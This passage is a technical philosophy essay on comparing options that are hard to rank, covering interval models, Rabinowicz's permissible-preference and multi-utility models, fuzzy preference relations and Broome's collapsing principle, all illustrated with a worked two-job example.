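In *Parity, Preference and Puzzlement*, Gert (2015) accepts that his original model had "serious formal problems" and replaces it with an improved interval model. He derives the new model from an account of practical rationality on which what is rational depends on how people respond to choices. He says the derivation matters more than the model and helps explain why we have a concept that Rabinowicz's model fits. He now regards his view, Chang's and Rabinowicz's as reinforcing one another.

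Someone who wants to keep the Range Rule could restrict it to sets that include improved versions of only one option. Suppose K is a government post with a fixed salary, while J's employer will negotiate. The options are then J, its improved versions and K, and the ranges in the first table represent them correctly. This may be all that a person with these offers needs. But the ranges then describe only what is on offer, and betterness also holds between options that nobody has offered. K with a slightly higher salary would be better than K, whether or not the government is willing to pay it, and once we include that option, ranges can no longer represent the options correctly.

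On a more promising defence, one job is better than another if it dominates the other or if its whole range lies above the other's, so ranges need not explain every case of betterness. Suppose J and K both have the range 6.4 to 7.6, and each small improvement raises both ends by 0.5. J+ is better than J by dominance, although their ranges overlap. The ranges of J+ and J++ start at 6.9 and 7.4, so they still overlap K's, but the range of J+++ starts at 7.9, so J+++ is better than K. The same holds with J and K exchanged. This defence passes the first four tests, and the two mirror-image jobs have the same range.

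In correspondence with Chang, Gert similarly suggested that an improved item might be better than the original for some reason other than the Range Rule. Chang replied that the Range Rule was supposed to model all comparisons between items. That is a fair reply to Gert, but it does not refute someone who never claims that the rule covers all comparisons. However, the combined relation, which uses dominance to compare jobs of the same kind and ranges only to compare jobs of different kinds, is not an interval order, because it contains the mutual-improvement pattern.

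The combined rule permits a strength of 7.5 for J and 7 for J+. A person who held both at once would prefer J to J+, so we must again forbid that combination. The defender then has to say which combinations of strengths are permissible across all the options. Rabinowicz's alternative starts with a set of permissible rankings of all the options together.

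## What does a set of utility functions add?

A set of different rankings can leave some pairs of options unranked, even though each ranking covers every pair. The economist Amartya Sen used this idea in a 1973 book on inequality. Reasonable measures of economic inequality sometimes disagree about which of two income distributions is more unequal. On Sen's "intersection approach", one distribution is more unequal than another only if all the relevant measures agree, so the pairs they disagree about are left unranked.

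Sen later proposed a range of weights for well-being, which Piggins and Salles (2007) illustrate with a diagram in *Instances of Indeterminacy*. Suppose a person's well-being depends on health and literacy, and it is unclear how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Each admissible weighting gives a straight line through the person's current state, joining the states that are equally good by that weighting. As the weighting varies, the line sweeps out two cones. States inside the cones are unranked relative to the current one, while those above the cones are better and those below are worse.

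Rabinowicz applies the same idea to betterness, and keeps Gert's view that the better option is the one we are required to prefer. He starts with the set of all rationally permissible preference orderings:

- x is better than y if every ordering in the set puts x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every ordering is indifferent between them.
- x and y are on a par if some orderings put x above y and others put y above x.

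Sen's orderings rank every pair of options, but Rabinowicz allows an ordering to leave some pairs unranked. He calls two options incomparable if no permissible ordering ranks them against each other.

These definitions avoid the problem that ranges had with duplicates. Two identical job offers tie in every ordering, so they are equally good however much people may differ about the job. The definitions also imply premise 4 of the small-improvement argument. If J and K tie in every ordering, and J+ is above J in every ordering, then J+ is also above K in every ordering.

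A multi-utility model is the numerical version, with utility functions in place of the orderings.

### The jobs with a range of weights

Let w be the weight on the first attribute and 1 − w the weight on the second, and suppose that every w from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. Then

value of J = 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

value of K = 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w.

Each small improvement adds 0.5 at every weight.

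| Job | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| J+ | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| J++ | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| J+++ | 7.9 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| K | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| K+ | 8.1 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

J+ has a higher value than K at weights 0.5 and 0.6 but a lower one at 0.4, so the two jobs are unranked and the model passes test 1. K+ has a lower value than J at 0.6, so it is not better than J, and the model passes test 2. J++ is still 0.2 below K at 0.4, as test 3 requires. J+++ is above K even at 0.4, the weight least favourable to it, so the model passes test 4. The model also treats the mirror-image jobs alike, which semiorders and interval orders could not do.

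### What separate ranges leave out

J and K both have values from 6.4 to 7.6, but J has its highest value at the weight where K has its lowest. The comparisons depend on this information, which the separate ranges omit.

With these ranges, Gert's Range Rule would not rank J+ above J, and comparing both ends of the ranges would rank J+ above K. If we instead compare the jobs at the same weight, J+ is always 0.5 above J, while its advantage over K varies from −0.7 to 1.7.

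Chang proposed a model of this kind in her 2002 book *Making Comparisons Count*. As Rabinowicz explains, Chang's model assigns each pair of options a range of differences between their values. One option is better than another if all the differences are positive. These ranges determine betterness but can omit connections between comparisons. For example, Monet, Cézanne and Mondrian might all be on a par, although anyone who prefers Monet to Mondrian should also prefer Cézanne to Mondrian. A set of orderings can include this requirement by excluding every ordering that violates it.

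For the jobs in the table, the multi-utility model gives the same results as the earlier proposal to combine ranges with dominance, but the two can differ for other jobs. A job with scores (10.5, 3.9) has a value of 6.54 at w = 0.4 and 7.86 at w = 0.6, so it is better than J at every admissible weight. The combined rule does not rank it above J, because the two ranges overlap and its lower second score prevents dominance. In general, a gain on the first attribute outweighs a loss on the second at every admissible weight if the loss is less than two-thirds of the gain. The combined rule does not count many of these trades as improvements.

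### When does such a set exist?

If the functions are not restricted further, the relation "at least as good as" has a multi-utility representation whenever it is transitive and every option is at least as good as itself. For each option y, we can define a function that gives 1 to every option at least as good as y and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as z, then by transitivity x scores at least as high as z on every function. If x is not at least as good as z, the function defined for z gives 1 to z and 0 to x. So x is at least as good as z exactly when it scores at least as high on every function.

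A preference relation is harder to represent with a set of utility functions if the functions must be continuous or the set must be finite. Evren and Ok (2011) investigate these cases in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* and find the requirements "surprisingly weak", except when the set must be finite.

The model can therefore represent every semiorder and interval order, as well as the orders of dimension three or more that ranges cannot represent. But any strict partial order that fits the judgements has a representation of this kind, so passing the first four tests counts little in the model's favour. The weights are informative because they mean something independently of the order they produce.

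Lotteries require more, because each function's expected value must respect the order. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility that allows some alternatives to be incomparable. He looked for a single function that gives better lotteries higher expected values and equally good lotteries the same one. Aumann (1964), a correction with the same main title, reports that one of the original theorems is false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the order, or if one strengthens the Archimedean assumption, which roughly rules out infinitely large differences in value.

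Even when such a function exists, it does not determine the order. For instance, we cannot tell from the jobs' total scores alone whether J and K are equally good or unranked, or whether J+ is better than K.

*Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (Gorno and Monteiro 2021, revised August 2026) gives an exact condition for the existence of a single function that preserves betterness and equal goodness. When the options are countable, the condition is that no cycle of "at least as good as" includes a step to a strictly better option. This excludes semiorders if we read "neither is better" as "equally good", since J and J+ would then both need the same value as K. A multi-utility model avoids this problem because it treats J and K as unranked.

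Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that under the other standard axioms a set of functions can represent the order completely. Manolo Sr. (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, apparently an earlier version under a pseudonym, spells out the conditions. The outcomes must form a compact metric space, as any finite set of outcomes does. The relation must be transitive, with every lottery at least as good as itself, and satisfy two axioms:

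- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, this remains true when we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is at least as good as the second.

The relation satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

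p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. (A set of functions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) So dropping completeness doesn't require giving up expected utility. It means using several utility functions where the classical theorem uses one.

Whether the theorem holds depends on the set of outcomes. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it holds for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes drawn from an arbitrary set. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) shows that it does in some cases but not in others.

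### How far does the order determine the set?

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same order. According to Manolo Sr., two sets of bounded continuous functions do so exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone. A set's cone consists of its functions, the constant functions, and everything obtained from these by taking sums, non-negative multiples and limits.

In the jobs example, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 alone give the same order as all the weights from 0.4 to 0.6. A job's value at an intermediate weight is an average of its values at those two, so if one job is better at both ends, it is better throughout. We could also multiply all the values at w = 0.4 by a thousand without changing the order. Since different sets of functions can give the same order, we can't infer from the order what share of the functions favour J. That share matters to anyone who wants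 to derive degrees of betterness from the set.

For Rabinowicz, the choice of set can also matter when betterness stays the same. If only the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are permissible, nobody may be indifferent between J and K, but people may be indifferent if 0.5 is permissible too. Rabinowicz considers requiring that indifference be permissible whenever both opposing preferences are. He also reports a possible counterexample from David Braddon-Mitchell, who suggests that one may prefer analytic to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but that indifference between them seems irrational.

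With only a few options and no lotteries, the order narrows down the admissible weights even less. Suppose these weights form a range centred on 0.5. The range passes the first four tests if its lower end is anywhere between 0.375 and about 0.417. Above 0.417, J++ is better than K, and below 0.375, J+++ is not better than K.

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, avoids choosing among sets by taking all the utility functions compatible with the order. For a finite set of options, a finite list of linear inequalities defines these functions, and the comparisons that hold under all of them are exactly those in the order. For J, J+, K and K+, the inequalities require only that J+ be worth at least as much as J, and K+ at least as much as K. The set therefore includes a function that assigns a million to both J and J+ and zero to both K and K+. This choice of set is not arbitrary,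 but it cannot justify the order, because we have to know the order to define the set.

### What are the members of the set?

The mathematics is the same whether we interpret the functions as sharpenings of "better", permissible preferences or rival theories of value, but what we should say about J and K depends on the interpretation.

If the functions are sharpenings, supervaluationists hold that "J is better than K" is neither true nor false. Every weight makes J better, K better or the two equally good, so it is still true that one of these three possibilities holds, although none of them is true by itself. If the functions are permissible preferences, it is false that J is better than K. Rabinowicz insists on this difference, and says that in the second case J and K are definitely on a par.

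Sen's view is close to supervaluationism. Piggins and Salles point out that he would only have to add that "this distribution is not more unequal than that one" is also true exactly when all the measures agree that it is not.

Chang treats her functions as legitimate ways of understanding the value in question, but denies that any indeterminacy is involved. Rabinowicz is puzzled by how an evaluation that puts J higher than K can be legitimate if J is definitely not better, since the evaluation is then incorrect. A preference for J doesn't have this problem, because it can be permissible even if J is not better.

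But a related objection applies to Rabinowicz's own account. If preferring J involves finding the reasons for it stronger, it is unclear how someone can consistently prefer J and judge that the two jobs are on a par. Rabinowicz replies that a person may treat their own weights as optional. Someone who uses a weight of 0.55 can find the reasons for J stronger and still accept that 0.45 is equally justified. This seems a good reply for the two jobs, where the disagreement is about the weights.

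Suppose instead that the functions come from rival theories of what makes a job good, and that only one theory is true. Then J may be better than K even if the functions disagree, and their disagreement shows only that we don't know whether it is, as Regan thought. If all the functions ranked J above K, we could safely conclude that J is better, but their agreement wouldn't be what makes it better. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) likewise treats a person whose utility functions conflict as reserving judgement.

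On all of these readings, each utility function ranks every pair of options, because for any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. Distinguishing parity from incomparability in Rabinowicz's way therefore requires replacing the functions with orderings that can leave some pairs unranked.

### Why these weights and no others?

If 0.5 is the only admissible weight, the model is a complete ranking and fails test 1. If all weights from 0 to 1 are admissible, J+++ is not better than K and the model fails test 4, as dominance does. Adding just the weight 0.3 to a set that ranks J+++ above K would leave them unranked, because at that weight J+++ has a value of 7.3 and K has 8.2. A defender of the model therefore needs a reason to exclude 0.3 beyond the claim that J+++ ought to be better.

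Supervaluationists have the same difficulty because, as Piggins and Salles note, their theory takes the notion of an admissible sharpening as primitive. Rabinowicz suggests that several sets of weights may be admissible if we could choose them "with equal justification". Admissibility then depends on reasons, so it can't be settled by a representation theorem. The symmetry of the two jobs is a reason to centre the range on 0.5, but it doesn't determine how wide the range should be.

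One can also start from easier comparisons. Suppose we are confident that a gain of 3 points on the first attribute makes up for any loss of less than 2 on the second, but not confident that it makes up for a larger loss. That sets the lower end of the range of weights on the first attribute at 0.4. If we accept the same judgement with the attributes exchanged, the upper end is 0.6. We can then work out that J+++ is better than K without having assumed it. This answers the charge of circularity, provided that the same weights apply to small trades and to comparisons between very different jobs. If they don't, the model may give the wrong result for J+++ and K, which would be a reason to revise it.

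### The sharp edge

Fixed limits on the weights also produce a sharp boundary. Adding an amount a to both of J's scores makes J better than K at every weight exactly when a is greater than 1.2. Adding 1.19 leaves the jobs unranked, while adding 1.21 makes J better, so the model fails test 5.

Piggins and Salles attribute this kind of objection to Broome. He imagines a row of churches, from an unimpressive chapel to St Peter's, and compares each with Stonehenge. It seems implausible that "more impressive than Stonehenge" changes from false to true at some exact point in the row.

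The versions of the model differ at the boundary. If we add exactly 1.2, J ties with K at w = 0.4 and has a higher value at every other weight. By Dubra and colleagues' definition, the improved J is better than K, because it is at least as good as K on every function but not vice versa. For Rabinowicz, it is at least as good as K, but neither better nor equally good. Chang would say that the two are on a par.

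We could remove this disagreement by excluding the end points 0.4 and 0.6. Whenever one option is better than another, every function would then give the better option a higher value. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) studies this property under the name "strict multi-representation". But the boundary would still be at 1.2.

Supervaluationists can reply that nothing changes directly from false to true. When the improvement is smaller than 1.2, "the improved J is better than K" is neither true nor false, at least until J becomes so bad that K is better at every weight. But the sentence still becomes true at an exact point, although Broome regards this transition as softer.

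Another reply is that the limits on the weights are themselves vague. Suppose the lower limit could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.41. The improvement J needs would then be somewhere from 1.08 to 1.32, and between those amounts it would be indeterminate whether J is better than K. Rabinowicz has combined permissible orderings with supervaluationism in other papers, so he can accept vague limits. But 1.08 and 1.32 are also sharp boundaries, and making them vague would only produce more sharp boundaries.

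The sharp edge could also be an artefact of using exact numbers, since nobody thinks that 0.4 is admissible and 0.399 is not. That is a fair defence of the model as an approximation, but it doesn't explain why the case for J seems to grow gradually, because the model leaves J, J+ and J++ all unranked. The requirement of unanimity ignores a difference between them that the set of weights contains. J has a lower value than K at every weight below 0.5, but J++ has a lower value only at weights below about 0.417.

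## What does it mean to be better to a degree?

A fuzzy preference relation can represent this difference between J and J++. It assigns each pair of options x and y a number p(x, y) from 0 to 1, the degree to which x is better than y. An ordinary relation is the special case in which every degree is 0 or 1.

A degree of this kind does not measure how much better one option is. J+ is only slightly better than J, but it is better to degree 1 because J has no advantage over J+. In *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, Barrett and Salles mention two interpretations of a degree of preference: how strongly someone prefers x to y, and how true it is that they prefer x to y. They say the second interpretation is always possible, but the first only in some cases.

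Two options can each be better than the other to a positive degree. In Barrett and Salles's example, a listener prefers the Berg Quartet's recording of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge* to some extent for its energy, and the Juilliard Quartet's to some extent for its poetry.

### Counting the weights

For the two jobs, we can get degrees from the set of weights. Suppose that the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 all count equally (a uniform distribution), and let the degree to which one job is better than another be the share of weights at which it has the higher value. J has a higher value than K when w is above 0.5, which is half the range. If we add a to both of J's scores, it has the higher value when w is above 0.5 − a/12, so

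degree to which the improved J is better than K = 0.5 + a/2.4

for any a between −1.2 and 1.2. This gives 0.5 for J, 0.71 for J+ and 0.92 for J++. J+++ has a higher value than K at every weight, so its degree is 1.

The model therefore passes test 5. Adding another 0.02 to J's scores never raises the degree by more than 0.01, so the case for J grows gradually. There is still a boundary at 1.2, where the degree reaches 1, but the degree is already almost 1 just below it.

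If "better" means "better to degree 1", the model also passes the first four tests, for the same reasons as the multi-utility model. Someone might object that a degree of 0.71 is enough to make J+ better than K. The general form of Broome's collapsing principle implies this.

### Strict and weak degrees

Barrett, Pattanaik and Salles introduced one kind of fuzzy preference in 1986, and Bhaskar Dutta introduced another in 1987. The first is strict, so its degrees are degrees of "better than". It has three conditions:

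- Nothing is better than itself to any positive degree.
- If x is better than y to degree 1, then y is better than x to degree 0.
- If x is better than y to a positive degree, and y is better than z to a positive degree, then x is better than z to a positive degree.

Dutta's relation is weak, meaning that r(x, y) is the degree to which x is at least as good as y, so r(x, x) is always 1. Barrett and Salles also require the weak relations they discuss to be connected, which means that r(x, y) and r(y, x) add up to at least 1.

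One then has to derive strict degrees from the weak ones, and there are several ways to do this. Dutta keeps the larger of r(x, y) and r(y, x) as a strict degree and sets the other to 0. If the two are equal, both strict degrees are 0. Richardson uses the amount by which r(x, y) exceeds r(y, x), or 0 if it does not. Orlovsky's rule for choosing among options uses the same difference. Banerjee uses 1 − r(y, x). For the jobs, this gives the original shares, because J and K tie at only one weight.

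| Compared with K | J | J+ | J++ | J+++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights favouring this job | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Share of weights favouring K | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Strict degree, Dutta | 0 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Strict degree, Richardson | 0 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1 |

Dutta's rule brings back the sharp boundary. J is better than K to degree 0, but the tiniest improvement to J raises the degree above 0.5. Richardson objected to this discontinuity, and his own rule avoids it.

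Under both rules, at most one of two options can be better than the other to a positive degree, so neither rule can represent the mixed feelings about the *Grosse Fuge*. *Decomposition of fuzzy relations* (Campión, Induráin and Raventós-Pujol, 2023) reports that most researchers in social choice accept this restriction. It seems right when the weak degrees are 0.9 and 0.05, but Campión and colleagues point out that when they are 0.65 and 0.64, it makes little sense to call one option clearly preferred. Llamazares rejects the restriction because vagueness can come from the many dimensions behind a preference. The vagueness about J and K comes from this source, so the shares seem a better choice of strict degrees for them.

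### Cut-offs and transitivity

A cut-off turns degrees into a yes-or-no relation by counting x as better than y when p(x, y) is at least some number. The most widely used transitivity condition for degrees, max-min transitivity, makes every such relation transitive:

p(x, z) ≥ min(p(x, y), p(y, z)).

Suppose the degree for x over z is always at least the smaller of the degrees for x over y and y over z. Then if the degrees for x over y and y over z both reach the cut-off, so does the degree for x over z. If the condition fails for some x, y and z, taking the smaller of the degrees for x over y and y over z as the cut-off gives a relation that is not transitive.

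But max-min transitivity conflicts with small improvements. J is better than K to degree 0.5, and K is better than J+ to degree 0.29. The condition then requires J to be better than J+ to at least degree 0.29, but J is not better than J+ to any degree. Barrett and Salles give the same argument with a sum of money, a slightly larger sum, and a third option that is hard to compare with either. The argument works whenever the degrees for J over K and K over J+ are both positive, so it also rules out the third of the 1986 conditions above.

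A weaker condition, Łukasiewicz transitivity, avoids the conflict:

p(x, z) ≥ p(x, y) + p(y, z) − 1.

Here 0.5 + 0.29 − 1 is negative, so the condition places no restriction on J and J+. Shares of weights always satisfy the condition. Suppose 80 per cent of the weights put x above y and 70 per cent put y above z. At least 50 per cent must then do both, and so also put x above z. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, prove a similar result for the proportion of voters who prefer one option to another.

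Duddy and Piggins derive two transitivity conditions from one principle, that "x is better than z" must be at least as true as "x is better than y and y is better than z". If the degree of an "and" claim is the lower of its parts' degrees, the principle gives max-min transitivity. If it is their sum minus 1 (or 0 if that is negative), the principle gives Łukasiewicz transitivity. Under either condition, if x is better than y and y is better than z, each to degree 1, then x is better than z to degree 1. They object that the 1986 conditions would allow x to be better than z to degree 0.01 in this case.

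The disadvantage of the weaker condition is that a cut-off can produce a cycle. Suppose job L scores (3, 1, 2) on three attributes, job M scores (2, 3, 1) and job N scores (1, 2, 3). Each of the three admissible weightings gives half the weight to a different attribute and a quarter to each of the other two.

| Attribute with half the weight | Value of L | Value of M | Value of N | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
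| First | 2.25 | 2 | 1.75 | L, M, N |
| Second | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 | M, N, L |
| Third | 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 | N, L, M |

This is the voting cycle that Condorcet discovered, with weightings in place of voters. L is better than M to degree 2/3, and M is better than N to degree 2/3, but L is better than N only to degree 1/3. This violates max-min transitivity, which requires L to be better than N to degree at least 2/3, but satisfies Łukasiewicz transitivity, which requires only 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. If "better" means "better at more than half the weightings", then L is better than M, M is better than N, and N is better than L.

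J, K and their improved versions cannot form such a cycle, because they have only two attributes. As w rises, the difference between two jobs' values changes at a constant rate, so the weights that favour one job always extend to one end of the range. A cut-off of 0.6 therefore gives the same result as requiring agreement at every weight from 0.48 to 0.52, apart from ties at the ends. Each cut-off above one half likewise corresponds to a narrower range of weights, so it gives a transitive relation. As the cut-off approaches one half, this range shrinks to the single weight 0.5, and the relation becomes the ranking by total score, which fails test 1.

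### Fuzzy semiorders and interval orders

A semiorder can be made fuzzy by making its threshold fuzzy. Suppose x is better than y to degree 0 if its value is at most 0.2 higher, and to degree 1 if its value is at least 0.4 higher, with the degree rising evenly in between. Each cut-off for the degree then gives an ordinary semiorder with its own threshold. With the values used earlier (7 for J, 7.25 for K and 7.5 for J+), K is better than J, and J+ is better than K, each to degree 0.25.

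This passes test 5 but still fails test 3, since J++ has the value 8 and is better than K to degree 1. Changing the values would not help, because a cut-off of 1 gives an ordinary semiorder, and no semiorder contains the 3+1 pattern.

More general definitions translate the axioms themselves into fuzzy terms. Scott and Suppes's second axiom, known as the Ferrers property, says that if a is better than b and c is better than d, then a is better than d or c is better than b. In the fuzzy version, the "and" claim must not have a higher degree than the "or" claim. Which relations this excludes depends on how we calculate the two degrees.

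If "and" takes the lower of two degrees and "or" the higher, the relation defined by each cut-off satisfies the ordinary axiom. J+ is better than J to degree 1, and K+ is better than K to degree 1, so either J+ must be better than K or K+ better than J to degree 1. Both shares are only 0.71, so the condition excludes them, just as the ordinary axiom excludes the mutual-improvement pattern.

With Łukasiewicz's rules, "or" adds the degrees, up to a maximum of 1. The condition then requires only that the two degrees add up to at least 1, and here they add up to 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42. The third axiom also holds here, since the degrees for J++ over K and K over J add up to 1.42 as well. Shares of complete rankings always satisfy both translated axioms, for the same reason that they satisfy Łukasiewicz transitivity. So a fuzzy semiorder in this sense can contain both patterns that ordinary semiorders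 exclude.

The choice of definition matters. Díaz, Induráin and colleagues (2011), in *Fuzzy semi-orders*, observe that equivalent definitions of an ordinary semiorder are no longer equivalent when extended to degrees. Induráin, Martinetti and colleagues (2011), in *On the Preservation of Semiorders from the Fuzzy to the Crisp Setting*, prove that cut-offs of a fuzzy semiorder may violate the ordinary axioms. *Weak and strong fuzzy interval orders* studies several fuzzy versions of the Ferrers property. It treats interval orders as structures without incomparability, in which two options are indifferent whenever neither is better, so it does not represent gaps in the ranking.

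### Where do the numbers come from?

In fuzzy logic, 0.71 is the degree to which "J+ is better than K" is true. This interpretation provides no method for finding the number and no reason why it should be 0.71 rather than 0.65.

Choice frequencies are easier to measure. If someone chooses J+ over K on 71 of 100 occasions, we could take 0.71 as the degree to which J+ is better. But frequencies describe the chooser, and two people can produce the same frequency for different reasons. Someone who thinks two jobs are exactly equally good may toss a coin and choose each half the time, and so may someone torn between J and K.

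A third possibility is that the degree measures confidence. In *Confidence in preferences*, Hill (2012) gives the example of someone who is confident that they would sacrifice one life to save a hundred, but less confident that they would sacrifice one to save five. He represents confidence by a series of sets of rankings, each containing the one before. A preference holds in a set if every ranking in the set agrees with it, and the larger the set in which it holds, the more confident the person is in it. To get a fuzzy relation, he divides the number of sets in which the preference holds by the total number of sets.

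For the jobs, we could use five sets of weights centred on 0.5, from the single weight 0.5 to the full range, each extending 0.025 further in both directions than the last. J+ is at least as good as K throughout the first two sets, J++ throughout the first four and J+++ throughout all five, so they are at least as good as K to degrees 0.4, 0.8 and 1. K is at least as good as J+ to degree 0, because K has the lower value at the weight 0.5, which belongs to every set. Hill's relation satisfies max-min transitivity, because if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z throughout a set, then x is at least as good as z throughout that set.

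Hill also gives a connected version, in which the degree is (1 + r(x, y) − r(y, x))/2. The degrees are then 0.5 for J, 0.7 for J+, 0.9 for J++ and 1 for J+++, very close to the shares of weights. As he notes, this version no longer satisfies max-min transitivity.

Shares have a clear meaning, but they depend on which weights are admissible and how we measure them. If only the weights 0.4 and 0.6 are admissible, the order of the jobs is the same as before, but J, J+ and J++ are all better than K to degree 0.5, and the model no longer passes test 5. We could also treat the ratio of the first weight to the second, instead of w, as uniformly distributed. This ratio runs from 2/3 to 3/2, and J has a higher value than K when it is above 1, so J is better than K to degree 0.6.

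We can reject that last result because the jobs are mirror images, but symmetry doesn't determine the degrees for J+ and J++. If weights near 0.5 count for more, with their importance falling evenly to zero at 0.4 and 0.6, J is still better than K to degree 0.5, but the degrees for J+ and J++ rise to 0.83 and 0.99. So the shares are much better evidence that the case for J grows gradually than they are for any particular degree.

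One could instead count the rankings without ties that agree with the partial order, weighting them equally. With only J and K, there are two such rankings, and J is better than K to degree 0.5. If we add J+, there are three, with K at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and J is above K only when K is at the bottom. J is then better than K only to degree 1/3, although nothing about J or K has changed.

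These shares can also produce cycles. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, examined every partial order on fourteen options and found that the relation "above in more than half the rankings" contains a cycle in about 3.6 of every 10,000. On nine options, only five partial orders have such a cycle.

### False precision

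The logician Alasdair Urquhart, whom Barrett and Salles quote, finds it extremely artificial to attach a precise number to a sentence like "Picasso's *Guernica* is beautiful". In *Liberty, equality and impossibility*, Subramanian (1993) similarly suggests that exact degrees somewhat misrepresent the indeterminacy they are supposed to represent. He adopts the "soft" relations of Basu, Deb and Pattanaik, which replace the numbers with ranked grades, such as "not at all", "a little", "mildly", "much" and "definitely".

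Grades can be higher or lower, but we can't add them, so Łukasiewicz transitivity no longer makes sense. Max-min transitivity still makes sense, and Subramanian adopts it, but it conflicts with small improvements here too. Barrett and Salles propose weaker conditions that are compatible with their money example. One requires that if x is definitely better than y, then x does at least as well as y against any third option. J+ must therefore do at least as well against K as J does, which seems right. Another, quasi-transitivity, requires that if x has a higher grade against y than y has against x, and the same is true of y and z, then it is also true of x and z. Quasi-transitivity excludes the voting cycle, so grades based on shares can violate it.

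With a finite number of grades, we again have sharp boundaries. As J's scores rise smoothly, there must be an exact point at which J goes from "mildly" to "much" better than K. We could add more grades to make the steps smaller, but we would then be claiming nearly as much precision as we do with numbers. It may be simpler to keep the numbers and treat them as approximate.

### Combining degrees of truth

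Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of a compound claim from the degrees of its parts, usually by taking the lower degree for "and" and the higher for "or". Piggins and Salles report a standard objection: if someone is a borderline case of being poor, then "this person is poor and not poor" is partly true, even though it is a contradiction. Similarly, "J is better than K and K is better than J" has degree 0.5, even though it is false at every weight.

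Łukasiewicz's rule for "and" correctly gives this claim degree 0. But it also gives degree 0 to "J is better than K and J is better than K", which should have degree 0.5 because it only repeats a claim of that degree. Both compounds join two claims of degree 0.5, so no rule that uses only the degrees of the joined claims can give the right answer for both.

Supervaluationists avoid the problem by evaluating the whole compound on each sharpening. If each weight is a sharpening, "J is better than K and K is better than J" is simply false, and "if J is better than K, then so is J+" is simply true. We can still give a compound a degree by counting the weights at which it is true, but we need to know which weights favour which job, and the degrees p(x, y) do not contain this information. Hill makes a similar point about his sets of rankings, which represent connections between comparisons that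 the fuzzy relation leaves out.

Piggins and Salles partly defend fuzzy logic. Someone who denies that every claim is either true or false may not feel bound to accept that "this person is poor or not poor" must be true, or that "poor and not poor" must be false. This is a reasonable reply about a borderline case of poverty, but it's less convincing about the two jobs. There may be some reason to call either job better, but it is hard to see how each could be even partly better than the other, all things considered.

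### Near-equality and conflict

We cannot tell from a degree of 0.5 alone whether two jobs are nearly identical or are like J and K. Two nearly identical jobs that score (7.1, 7) and (7, 7.1) are each better than the other to degree 0.5, as are J and K. If we add 0.5 to both scores of the first job, it becomes better than the second to degree 1, but the same improvement to J makes it better than K only to degree 0.71.

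Some authors therefore use separate degrees for strict preference, indifference and incomparability, as in *On fuzzy strict preference, indifference, and incomparability relations* (1993). With ordinary relations, two options are indifferent if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. By analogy, the nearly identical jobs could each be at least as good as the other to degree 0.9, while J and K could each be at least as good as the other only to degree 0.1. This approach gives up connectedness, since J and K's two degrees would add up to only 0.2.

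Shares cannot work this way, because at every weight at least one of the two jobs is at least as good as the other. In the decompositions that Campión and colleagues study, the degree of indifference is the smaller of the degrees to which each option is at least as good as the other. The degree of indifference between J and K would then be 0.5, although they have the same value at only one weight.

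A better method is to count the weights at which the difference is small. Suppose two jobs are about equally good at a given weight if their values differ by less than 0.3. The nearly identical jobs are then about equally good at every weight. J and K are about equally good at only a quarter of the weights, and each is clearly better than the other at three-eighths. These figures distinguish near-equality from conflict, but the margin of 0.3 is a threshold like Luce's, and anyone who uses it has to justify choosing that number.

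## Does a higher degree of betterness already make an option better?

If we count the admissible weights, J+ is better than K to degree 0.71, and K is better than J+ to degree 0.29. Perhaps the higher degree makes J+ simply better. In a 1997 essay, Broome proposed a principle that implies this and used it to argue that hard comparisons are vague and that the ranking has no real gaps.

### Hard and soft incommensurateness

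Broome's arguments use a standard configuration: a chain of options, each better than the one before, and a fixed option to compare them with. Let the fixed option be job K and the chain be versions of job J with increasing scores. The lowest-scoring versions are worse than K and the highest-scoring are better. For the versions in between, it is not definite that J is better, that K is better, or that they are equally good. Broome calls such pairs incommensurate.

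Incommensurateness is hard, in his terms, if it is definite that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. It is soft if these matters are merely vague. Raz's gaps and Chang's parity are both hard.

The chain has two borderlines, one where versions of J stop being worse than K and one where they start being better. Broome illustrates how these can relate by comparing the redness of a reddish orange with that of colours ranging from bluish purple to pure red. The two borderlines may coincide, which he calls matching vagueness, or they may overlap only in part. If they don't overlap at all, the colours between them are definitely neither redder than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red, and the incommensurateness there is hard.

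The incommensurateness of J+ and K is soft if each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better", and hard if the weights are permissible preferences, as Rabinowicz holds.

### Why a hard gap would need sharp edges

Broome's collapsing principle has a special version and a general one. The special version, applied to betterness, is:

x is better than y whenever "y is better than x" is false but "x is better than y" is not.

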